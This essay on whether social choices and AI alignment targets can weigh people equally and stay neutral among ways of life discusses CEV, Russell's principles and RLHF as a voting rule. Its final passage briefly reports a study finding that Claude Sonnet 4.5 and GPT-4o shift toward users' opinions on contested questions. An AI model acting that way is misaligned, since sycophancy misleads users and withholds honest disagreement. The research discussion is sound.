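The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in "Irreducibly Social Goods" that utilitarians can't account for goods of this kind. Rothfork explains in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments* that Taylor thinks their mistake is to treat every good as belonging to some individual. Many things are good in the way they are only because people share a background of understanding. A joke in Welsh needs people who know Welsh, and a citizen's pride in self-government needs fellow citizens who take part in it. Taylor thinks it is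 confused to value the culture only as a means to the jokes and the pride, because a means could be replaced by something else with the same result, and nothing else could produce these results. He concludes that if the experiences are worth having, the cultures that make them possible are worth fostering, "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

Taylor seems right that a language is not a tool like a flood wall. But something irreplaceable can still get its value from what it is part of. Welsh may be valuable because it is an essential part of what is good in its speakers' lives.

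Raz holds roughly this position. In *The Morality of Freedom* he rejects moral individualism because he thinks some collective goods, such as living in a tolerant society, are valuable in themselves. Yet he thinks anything good is good because of what it contributes to human life. According to *Liberalism, Communitarianism, and the Politics of Identity*, he answers the charge of individualism by treating collective goods as part of a good life, not just a means to it.

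An individualist can therefore say that social goods matter through the people who share them. Suppose a language has 50 speakers, and each gets a benefit of 0.1 from every other speaker. Each speaker's benefit is then 4.9, and the total is 245. If one of them emigrates, she loses 4.9 and the other 49 lose 0.1 each, so the total falls by 9.8. An official who looked only at her loss would miss half the damage, but one who compares everyone's situation before and after can measure all of it while counting only benefits to individuals.

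This reply applies to a language only if its speakers, present or future, would be worse off without it. If the speakers' grandchildren will grow up with another language and live just as well, the reply gives no reason to protect the first one, yet many Welsh speakers would still think that something had been lost. In "The Politics of Recognition" (1992), Taylor observed that Quebec's policies were meant not only to let people speak French if they wanted to, but also to ensure that future generations would include French speakers. An official who counted only benefits to individuals could support such a policy if it made those generations better off, but not merely because it kept the language alive.

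Common worship is also a mixed case. A congregation gives its members company, music and help when they are ill, and all of this is good for them. But they may believe that they owe God worship whether or not it does anyone any good. An individualist who counts the service as a benefit to the worshippers has left out what they consider the point of it. (A theologian could rescue the reply by including God among the individuals, though hardly with a weight of 1.)

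### Ubuntu

Some traditions give relationships a more central place than Raz does. Ubuntu is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa for humaneness towards others, and people often explain it with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu called social harmony "the greatest good". On this view, people who pursue their own chosen aims and leave one another alone are missing what matters most. Tutu's view conflicts with an individualist conception of the good but not with impartiality among persons, because he didn't count anyone for less. He thought apartheid had dehumanised the people who enforced it as well as its victims, and that ubuntu called for concern for both.

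Another idea in African philosophy could conflict with impartiality. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984) that people become persons in the full sense only by taking their place in a community and meeting its obligations, and that they can fail. If officials weighted people's interests by how fully they had become persons, an elder would count for more than a young man who had neglected his family. Menkiti's account doesn't have to imply this, because one can admire the elder more and still treat the young man's pain as equally important.

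The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti gave the community too much power to define people. He defended what he called moderate communitarianism, the view that people are social by nature but can judge their community's practices and have rights that it must respect. He cited an Akan proverb that all human beings are children of God and none is a child of the earth, and took it to mean that everyone has intrinsic worth. So a defender of equal weight can find the idea already within this tradition.

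### A valley that nobody visits

The individualist reply is weakest where a good has no connection with anybody's life. Suppose a council could make each of its 1,000 residents slightly better off by quarrying a remote valley that nobody visits. The council should quarry it if all value is value for individuals and no other creature's interests are at stake, but perhaps not if the valley's beauty is worth something in itself. The council would count its residents equally in either case.

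Some residents want the valley left alone, and an individualist might point out that the council can count this preference. But these residents could object, like the ecologist who opposed the dam, that the valley's value doesn't depend on what anyone prefers.

Sidgwick thought it irrational to aim at beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore disagreed in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or can see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it plainly better that the beautiful one exist. Nine years later, in *Ethics*, he had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness. Neither answer affects how much weight one person should have compared with another, since nobody lives in either world.

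## Proposals for an AI that serves everyone's values equally

Some AI researchers have asked what a machine should aim at if its decisions might affect everyone alive. The two best-known answers both try to avoid favouring anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that the machine do what humanity would want if it had learned and thought much more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants the machine to satisfy people's preferences as far as it can.

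### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition.

The AI would estimate everyone's volition, meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up longer together. It would act where people's volitions agree. To explain the third condition, Yudkowsky supposes that Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. He believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people one day. The AI would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

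Extrapolation can go wrong because Fred's future wishes may be unpredictable, contradict one another, or be too far from his present ones for him to understand. The worse these problems get, the less Yudkowsky would have the AI do based on the extrapolation, though he would still trust its warnings after he had stopped trusting its positive instructions.

He meant this only as a starting point. The AI would ask extrapolated humanity what should govern the future, and would replace itself with whatever the answer was. So he included no list of values, or even a bill of rights. He guessed that humanity would add one, but thought that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong. He accepted that an extrapolated majority of 80% might then disenfranchise the other 20%. He would not let the programmers alter a running AI to prevent this, but until they set it irrevocably in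 motion, they could shut it down or let a "Last Judge" look at the result and decide whether to go ahead.

Yudkowsky argues against giving anyone extra weight. When Dennis claims that he should own the world, Yudkowsky answers that he will delete the adviser's name from any advice he receives, so Dennis can't usefully tell him to give the world to Dennis. The programmers also get no larger vote than anyone else.

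This argument doesn't exclude a zealot who wants his faith to rule but asks nothing for himself, so Yudkowsky offers another. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building the AI and fear that their own mistake could ruin the future of Islam. They wonder how they would advise an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. The best advice he might accept is to look beyond his present opinions and include everybody, so they decide to take that advice themselves.

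Like Barry's argument, the scheme relies on both equality and doubt. Deleting names makes it impartial among persons, but the programmers give up writing their religion into the machine only because they fear they may be wrong. A programmer certain of his faith would have no reason to look for advice that could also rescue an atheist. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he is assuming unusual caution.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, compares the scheme to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, but both might agree to let it find the answer by sound scientific method. The scientists, however, already agree about what counts as evidence, whereas someone who thinks people learn what is right by revelation doesn't share a method with someone who thinks they learn it by argument.

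### Russell's preference-satisfying machine

Russell proposes three principles in *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell wants a machine that will respond to people's values and needs "whatever they are", so the designers don't have to decide which ones are good.

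A machine that serves many people must combine their preferences. In talk slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published, Russell uses Harsanyi's weighted sum to do this. He also proposes to "zero out" what he calls negative-altruism preferences, and gives sadism, pride and envy as examples.

A simple model shows what this does. Suppose a woman's utility is

U = w + cv

where w is her own well-being, v is her neighbour's, and c is how much she cares about the neighbour. If she is kind, c is positive, and if she is envious, it is negative. Let c be −0.5, and suppose the neighbour could build an extra room that would raise v by 1. Counting the envy, the room adds 1 − 0.5, or 0.5, to the total. Russell's filter changes c to 0, and the room then adds 1.

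Few people will object to the sadist losing influence. Pride and envy are harder cases because some ways of life depend on comparison. The competitors in Rawls's divided society want to win, which requires others to lose. If the filter treats that wish as pride, it discounts something central to their conception of the good while discounting nothing comparable for the contemplatives.

The filter also leaves kindness in, so although the machine gives equal weight to everyone's preferences, it gives more weight to the well-being of people with more friends. Suppose a popular man has 10 friends, each with a c of 0.1 towards him. When the machine adds up everyone's utility, his well-being has a weight of 1 for himself plus 0.1 for each friend, for a total of 2, while a recluse's has a weight of 1. If both have a toothache and there is only one dentist, the popular man goes first. Removing malice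 therefore doesn't solve Dworkin's problem of Sarah and her admirers.

### Choices that the designers have to make

Any such proposal must settle who counts, what information to collect from each person, how to refine that information, how to put different people's values on a common scale, and how to combine the results. Each choice can favor some conceptions of the good over others, even if everyone is given equal weight.

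Yudkowsky starts with the billions of people alive today and would let the majority of their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. He strongly dislikes the idea of giving wise and kind people more weight, because it resembles disenfranchisement. The dead are not counted, and future generations count only if living people care about them. This suits people who think that morality concerns the living, but someone who believes that ancestors are still members of the community will think that the AI excludes most of its members.

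Learning from behaviour, as Russell proposes, favours aims that show up in what people do. A man who believes in fasting but often fails to fast may behave much like a man who enjoys his food. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that the same choice can come from a deep commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the AI. A wish that something be left alone may not affect behaviour until somebody threatens that thing. Russell acknowledges that behaviour is a poor guide, partly because people are irrational, emotional and inconsistent, and their preferences change. But correcting for irrationality requires a view of which actions were mistakes.

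Designers could also learn from what people write. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model, which is trained on texts from many social positions and occupies none of them, might offer a "view from everywhere". Such texts don't represent everyone equally, however, because people who write a great deal contribute more than people who don't. Neuman also warns against calling a model's moral judgments unbiased, since this would make one historical morality the standard for all the others.

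The most consequential choice is probably how to idealise people. If the AI asks what each person would conclude after reflecting alone, it favours conceptions of the good on which individuals should work out their own aims. One of Cassian's monks, who thinks that a person becomes wise by obeying a master, would expect long solitary reflection to lead people astray. Yudkowsky says that the AI shouldn't extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people grow up among others and learn to be kind from them.

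But his alternative isn't neutral either. He imagines people growing up together with the rest of humanity, but some communities live apart because they think outsiders would corrupt their children. An AI that simulated centuries of mixing might find that such a community's way of life had disappeared, and conclude that its members didn't really want it.

Yudkowsky would reply that the AI extrapolates people only as they wish it to, so the monk can decline. This helps, but the AI still needs a starting point. Yudkowsky says it is circular to ask what a person would think wisdom was if he were wiser, but that one can ask what he would think it was if he knew more and thought faster, and then continue from there. The AI therefore begins with knowledge and speed of thought, and the monk's ideas about obedience matter only as far as they survive that first step. If the AI began by asking what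 people would want after years of prayer, it might reach different conclusions, and Yudkowsky's critics could fairly call that starting point a religious bias.

Scaling raises the same problems as the village hall, where the prayer meeting won under some rules and the games under others. Yudkowsky originally wanted wishes to count for more if people held them with strong emotion or a settled philosophy, and for less if they were muddled. A strong preference of 10% of humanity could then outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. This favours the devout and the dogmatic over people who hold their views as tentatively as Barry thought they should. Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that such rules might not belong in the starting design, but Arbital's account still allows a few people with strong wishes to outweigh many with weak ones. In its example, a small group of vegans could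 protect animals if hardly anyone else gained much from hurting them.

If the AI combines the results by acting only where people's wishes agree, it would stop a catastrophe but wouldn't choose anyone's pizza toppings. This is better for people who want to be left alone than for Kis's communalists, whose way of life requires a whole society to be arranged in a certain way and who can't expect everyone to agree to that. Yudkowsky would also require less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about, which makes such a society even harder for them to get.

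A weighted sum avoids the need for agreement, but the weights may not stay equal. Russell's slides cite a result, from work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, that when people disagree about what will happen, a machine has to shift weight towards those whose predictions come true if it is to be efficient as judged by each person's own beliefs. Suppose two villagers start with equal weights, and one thinks the spring has an 80% chance of drying up this year, while the other thinks 20%. If it dries up, their weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one. Both might accept this in advance, like Broome's two bettors, because each expects to be right. But the one who was wrong then has less influence over everything, including unrelated questions about music or worship.

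### A burial ground

Suppose a town of 100 people asks an AI whether to build homes on an old burial ground. Building would give 70 residents 1 unit of benefit each. The other 30 believe that nobody may disturb the ground. The AI weights every resident equally, but its designers still have to decide what to count for the 30.

| What the AI counts for the 30 | For building | Against building | Decision |
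|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting distress, 0.5 each | 70 | 15 | Build |
| Full preferences, 3 each | 70 | 90 | Don't build |
| Only preferences about their own lives | 70 | 0 | Build |
| An absolute duty | 70 | No number | None |

If the AI counts distress, it treats the burial ground as a source of unpleasant feelings. The 30 will object that building would be just as wrong if they never found out. Counting their full preferences comes closer to what they care about, and they win if each preference is worth more than 70/30, or about 2.33. If the AI drops external preferences, as Dworkin once suggested, it ignores the 30's preferences on this question, because they concern the graves and not the 30's own lives. Russell's filter would keep these preferences, because wanting to leave the dead in peace involves no malice or envy.

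Idealising people can reverse the decision without changing anybody's weight. Suppose the AI counts full preferences and predicts that 20 of the 30, if they knew more, would stop believing that the dead can be wronged and wouldn't mind either way. Opposition then falls from 90 to 30, so the AI builds. If it predicts instead that 10 of the 70 would come to share their neighbours' reverence for the dead, the count is 60 for building and 120 against.

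The last row of the table differs in kind because a person who believes in an absolute duty to the dead thinks that no number of homes could outweigh it, so no number of units would represent its value to her. Spizzirri argues that the usual assumption that human values take the form of a utility function is itself a moral commitment. An AI can keep a list of values without comparing them, but when it has to act, it must weight them implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a human.

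The designers might give the duty infinite weight. Then a single objector could stop the building, and the total would be undefined if another resident believed in an absolute duty to house the homeless. Giving everyone a veto instead would be impartial, since all 100 residents would have the same power, but it would favour anyone content with things as they were.

An AI that acted only when people agreed might refuse to decide. If the residents then voted, they would choose to build by 70 to 30. Refusing to decide leaves the question to some other procedure that also has winners and losers.

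### Bargaining with people who want others harmed

Extrapolated people could also negotiate. Arbital's account refers to a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom designed for someone unsure which moral theory is true. Delegates for each theory bargain and vote in an imaginary parliament. In the version for humanity, each person has a delegate.

Cederborg found a serious fault in this design in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The delegates must bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, with each proposal's chance equal to its share of the votes, although no lottery takes place. De Vries would use a similar lottery to choose between the art museum and the opera house. The bargaining rule is meant to protect minorities, because without it even a narrow majority could do as it liked to everyone else.

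Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Suppose they are 1% of the population, and suppose the other 99% agree about everything. For each of the 99%, the best future is worth 1, an empty future is worth 0 and the fanatics' favourite future is worth −100. If the two sides can't agree, each heretic expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

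This is worse than nothing, so the heretics should let the fanatics use all the world's resources as they please if the fanatics give up the punishment. If the AI can devise a punishment worth −1,000, the expected value is −9.01, and the heretics should even agree to a lesser punishment worth −9. Cederborg's own example of a lesser punishment is already hideous, and he says the lesser punishment can be as bad as one likes if the AI can think of something far worse.

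Everyone in this parliament has one delegate and the same chance in the lottery, so the rules are impartial among persons. But someone who wants the others tortured has more bargaining power than someone who wants a garden, because the crueller a person's wish, the more the others will concede to prevent it. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page agreeing that this was a sufficient reason not to start negotiations from such a lottery.

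Some readers of Cederborg's post thought the problem might not arise in practice. One doubted that anyone would still want eternal torture for others after careful reflection. Cederborg replied that the procedure gives an advantage to whoever most wants to hurt people in any group it is applied to, so removing religious fanatics would only pass the advantage to someone else. That seems right, although how much it matters depends on how cruel the worst remaining wish is.

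To fix this, he suggests that the AI ignore any preference about Steve, an ordinary member of the public, unless the preference shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI's taking it into account. The same rule would protect everybody else. The fanatics could no longer threaten the heretics, and nobody would get special treatment.

The repair depends on what counts as concern for someone's well-being. An inquisitor may want to punish a heretic to save his soul, and believe that nothing could be kinder. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of the phrase, which would presumably exclude the inquisitor, but common sense about well-being is itself a conception of the good, though a widely shared one. Letting Steve define his own well-being would protect him more reliably, but a missionary's hopes for Steve would then count only if Steve shared them.

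Cederborg argues that almost anyone in Steve's position has good reason to insist on the rule, but he doesn't claim that it is neutral or that an AI without it would be objectively bad. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he extends the objection to every AI that does what a group wants. Even if her wishes get the same weight as everyone else's, one person among billions has no real influence over which preferences about her such an AI adopts, so she has no particular reason to expect it to help her.

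### Targets other than preferences

Several recent proposals give up the idea that an AI should match people's preferences. "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment", by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, instead proposes that AI follow standards negotiated by everyone with a stake, according to Kazeev and Phan's summary in *Position* (2026). Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims, also look for principles that come from a fair process.

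Such a process could take account of the absolute duty to the dead, because people can object without putting a number on their objection. But it would face the difficulties of Barry's agreement test. If the 30 may appeal to their beliefs about the dead, the 70 may appeal to theirs, and the talks may never end. If neither side may appeal to its conception of the good, the 30 lose their main reason, whereas the 70 can still say that people need homes. Kazeev and Phan raise a different worry, that if the negotiators hold bad enough values, a fair procedure may endorse those values.

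*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions should use richer descriptions of what people care about. A preference ranking can show that someone puts career before relationships, but not whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. The paper's "thick models of value" would record people's reasons, show how one value supports another, and separate lasting values from tastes, fads and addictions. They would also represent things that people value together, such as trust within a community, a feature that Taylor and the communalists should welcome.

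Edelman and colleagues say their approach imposes no particular vision of flourishing. They compare it to a grammar, which limits what can be a sentence without determining what anyone says. But a grammar of values can exclude part of what someone believes. A hedonist may think the best life is a succession of tastes and passing enthusiasms with no deeper purpose. If the model classifies these as "tastes" rather than "values", it favours people who can give reasons for how they live. Edelman and colleagues object that theories which correct people's preferences depend on judgments about flourishing and authenticity that come from elsewhere. This objection seems to apply to their own distinction between tastes and values as well.

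In the burial ground case, a thick model would at least correctly describe the dispute as one between a need for housing and a duty to the dead. This might help the residents find a solution that both sides like, such as another site. If there is no other site, the AI still has to choose between the two sides, even though it understands everyone's reasons.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should promote flourishing by actively helping people to live well, instead of merely avoiding harm. Their proposal resembles perfectionism, except that it leaves the choice of goals to individual users and their communities. One person might want an assistant that simply follows instructions, another might want one that holds her to her ethical ideals, and a monk could presumably ask for one that reminds him of his vow of obedience.

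The proposal by Laukkonen and colleagues accommodates many ways of life, but it gives a special place to choosing one's own. They say that the pursuit of flourishing should remain an expression of human agency, and a traditionalist might answer that the life he was born into doesn't need his authorisation. They would let both users and communities set the AI's goals, but these goals can conflict, for example when a religious village wants its assistants to discourage young people from leaving and a young woman asks hers about universities. Personal settings also can't determine what happens to land that 100 people share.

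Kazeev and Phan reject neutrality more openly. They argue that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences, because many widely held values do harm. Among their examples is the belief, which about 30% of adults worldwide hold, that a child can't be brought up properly without physical punishment. They propose a fixed floor in place of preferences. The AI's objective is competence at solving the user's actual problem, and it must stay within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Above the floor it should adapt to local customs and to legitimate differences of value, such as those between economic growth and conservation. (They make an exception for imperial units, which they call an offence against science and common sense.)

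Proponents of the floor acknowledge the charge that it belongs to one culture, and grant that any defence of it comes from within a tradition. They reply that each part of it depends on something other than opinion. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system represents as true, and the rule of law on whether officials apply rules predictably. They also compare the floor to Rawls's primary goods, because people with almost any aims need accurate information and reliable rules.

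This makes the floor widely useful, but not neutral. A family may believe it is right to hide a fatal diagnosis from a dying grandmother, but an honest AI wouldn't tell her she is getting better. Kazeev and Phan accept this consequence. They criticise Yudkowsky's scheme because an AI following it would deceive people if idealised humanity approved of kind lies, whereas theirs would not. They are right that the schemes differ here, but an external benchmark for honesty measures whether an AI is honest and doesn't show that honesty should always take priority.

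The floor also seems too low for its purpose. Kazeev and Phan want it to keep AI from endorsing segregation by caste. But people can segregate marriages by caste while stating the facts accurately, telling no lies and applying the rules consistently. Kazeev and Phan say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, and their test allows local variation in disputes without a benchmark unless one side breaches the floor. To exclude caste segregation, they would need a further rule that gives every person equal standing, which doesn't follow from accuracy, competence, honesty or predictable law.

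## Equal votes and neutral answers in AI systems now in use

Nobody has built an AI that extrapolates humanity's volition, but chatbot companies already combine many people's judgments when they train a system on raters' opinions of its answers. They also publish rules about how the system should treat people who disagree. Both practices involve a kind of equality among persons and a kind of neutrality, though often not neutrality among conceptions of the good.

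### Training on comparisons

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which starts with a language model that can already write fluent answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Raters see a question with two possible answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before.

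The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If one answer scores a point higher, the formula predicts that they will choose it 73% of the time. These predictions make sense if raters share a standard and sometimes misjudge. If raters disagree because they have different values, each answer still gets only one score, so the training has to resolve their disagreement.

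The reward model is trained without information about who made which choice. If two raters exchanged all their choices, every score would stay the same, which resembles impartiality among persons. But only raters have any influence, and training gives each choice equal weight, so a rater who compares twice as many pairs as a colleague has twice the influence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists a widely used dataset about helpful and harmless answers as having 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

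### Interchangeable voters and interchangeable options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a voting rule as anonymous if the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots, and as neutral if swapping two options on every ballot also swaps them in the result. An option can be a candidate, a tax rate or a chatbot's answer. Neutrality in this sense requires only that the rule treat all options on the ballot alike.

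In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that these symmetries nearly determine how to choose between two options. Majority rule is the only method that is anonymous, is neutral, and responds to support as one would expect. In particular, if an option is tied and one more voter comes to support it, it must win.

But majority rule can't always pick a winner. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad although her father is ill. One rater prefers the answer "go" and another prefers "stay". *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives a short proof that no anonymous and neutral rule can choose a single answer here. Suppose a rule chooses "go". If both raters swap the two answers on their ballots, neutrality requires the rule to choose "stay". But the raters have in effect just traded ballots, so anonymity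 requires it to choose "go" again.

To get a single answer, a rule has to break one of the symmetries. It can break anonymity by letting a particular rater decide ties, or break neutrality by using a fixed order of answers to settle them. With two answers, the problem arises only when the number of raters is even, but with three answers, three raters are enough. Suppose one rater ranks the answers go, delay, stay, a second ranks them delay, stay, go, and a third ranks them stay, go, delay. Each answer then loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

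A chatbot has a further possibility, because it can give different answers on different occasions. If it said "go" half the time and "stay" half the time, it would respect both symmetries on average, though each user would still get one answer. The usual training doesn't aim for this. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the chance of an answer after training is proportional to

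(its chance before training) × e^(β × its score)

where β measures how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. If the raters split evenly, both answers have the same score, and their relative frequency doesn't change. So if the model wrote "go" four times as often as "stay" before this training, it will continue to do so. The model's earlier habits break the tie, and they break it in favour of an answer rather than a rater.

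### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the training follows a voting rule, though its designers didn't choose it as one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

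Suppose six raters rank the answers to the woman's question in the order go, delay, stay, and four rank them delay, stay, go.

| Answer | Preferred to "go" by | Preferred to "delay" by | Preferred to "stay" by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Delay | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Stay | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives "delay" the highest score, although a majority prefers "go" to either alternative. This happens because training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average matches its actual average, and a higher score always means a higher predicted average. The scores here are about 1.2 for "go", 1.5 for "delay" and 0 for "stay". They imply that 42% of raters prefer "go" to "delay", but 60% do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the reward model describes a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain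 everybody's choices. In this example, that user slightly prefers the compromise, "delay", which only four of the ten raters put first.

Borda's rule is anonymous and neutral, but it tends to favour answers that few people dislike over answers that some people love and others hate. As Halpern and colleagues note, critics have long complained that this rewards blandness. The rule may therefore disadvantage an uncompromising way of life even though it treats all options on the ballot alike.

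The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. If 80 students each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and 20 each gain 10, the information adds 120 units in total. But raters like these would vote 80 to 20 against it, and the chatbot would learn to leave it out. A utilitarian would object to this result. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could do a lot of harm.

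In effect, Borda's rule puts everyone on a common scale by counting how many answers each person likes less than a given answer. It is one more way of equalising people's claims, like the rules for scaling utilities in the village hall. (If indifference counts as half a preference, the prayer meeting and the games tie, as they did under range scaling.)

Better mathematics can't fully recover the missing information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang compare the average satisfaction a method achieves with the highest average possible. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and people choose the more satisfying of two answers 73% of the time when the difference is 0.1. If each person makes only one comparison, for any method there are populations in which it achieves only about a fifth of the highest possible average. The standard method can do much worse when the model has to stay close to its earlier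 behaviour. These are worst cases, not measurements of actual chatbots. Halpern and colleagues describe remedies, such as asking each person for two comparisons instead of one, or recording how long people take to choose.

The result also depends on which answers the raters see. If nobody had written "stay", "go" would have beaten "delay" by 60% to 40%. Adding "stay" changes the result, even though every rater prefers "delay" to it. If the model keeps "stay" but writes four versions of "go" that differ only in wording, and raters split evenly between any two of them, each version averages 54% and the average for "delay" falls to 52%. "Go" then wins again, although no rater's preferences among the three options have changed.

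Ariel Procaccia and co-authors have proposed correcting for such near-copies by giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. Someone has to decide how to measure resemblance. A program might treat "obey your father" and "obey God" as near-copies, though a believer might regard them as very different advice.

Small changes in the procedure can also replace Borda's rule with another. If developers record only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, as many do, "Go" wins both its contests and gets the highest score. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that changing the formula that measures the reward model's errors also changes the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that no such training is value-neutral, because every version implies some rule for collective decisions.

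Raters who know the rule can exploit it. If three of the six who prefer "go" pretended to like "delay" least, the average for "delay" would fall from 70% to 55%, and "go" would win.

The mathematical result assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to score millions of answers with one set of parameters, and they can fail the simpler test of ranking one answer above another when every rater prefers the first. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Halpern and colleagues report that reward models that add up weighted features of an answer can fail this test. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a training method that makes them fail it less often.

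Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote. When three raters' rankings form a cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time, but when one answer beats all the others, it always gives that answer. In the example with ten raters, the chatbot would always say "go", and the four who like that answer least would never get the answer they want. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes to represent groups in proportion to their size instead, as De Vries's weighted lottery would.

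### Answers that nobody offers

All these rules choose among the answers they are given. Suppose the model offers the raters four replies to the woman's question: follow her dream, do whatever she would regret least, list what she wants from life, or put her own well-being first. The vote can be anonymous and neutral, and some of the replies may lead her to stay, but all four assume that her own wishes should decide the matter. A rater who thinks a daughter has a duty to her father, whatever she wants, can only vote for the reply that seems least bad, and the reward model will record this as a preference for that reply.

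Zhang and colleagues tested whether real chatbots offer too narrow a choice. They commissioned a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of the requests, each with four answers, and chose a favourite answer to each. Three answers were written to differ in their values, with one at each end of a scale and a balanced one between them. The fourth was the default reply of a language model, Llama 3.3.

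The main analysis used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy. People's values varied widely within every country. Average scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people leaned towards each combination of values.

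Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used another model to judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the answers favored secular and self-expressive values, and they matched only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional answer, and 30% contained at least one that expressed survival values. This pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers in Hindi leaned the other way.

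The 41% figure compares positions on two broad scales, so it doesn't mean that the other 59% of people disliked the chatbots. Someone with traditional values may be happy with a secular travel guide. The main analysis also left out cases where participants chose Llama's default reply, which some of them may have liked best. The language model used as a judge makes mistakes, though it agreed with the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of the answers they had written.

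A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the answers raters choose from limit what they can teach a model. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rater who always chose the answer closer to a particular set of values, such as traditional ones, and used these choices to train models by several methods. When the answers came from ordinary sampling, even from 21 different models, the trained models expressed those values hardly more than before.

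To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. Models fine-tuned on these sets beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The researchers used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

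This lets duty to the father win a vote, but it doesn't make the ballot neutral among conceptions of the good. Somebody still decides which values count as diverse and how many answers each gets, and under Borda's rule the number of answers can change the winner. A Confucian and a Catholic may both be "traditional" on the survey's scale yet want very different advice.

A company could avoid the vote by giving each user the answer that suits her. Its system would tell the ambitious daughter to go and the dutiful one to stay. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that such a system looks pluralist across the population, but each user hears her own view repeated and never learns that reasonable people disagree. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions, and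 scored low on whether they did so for good reasons.

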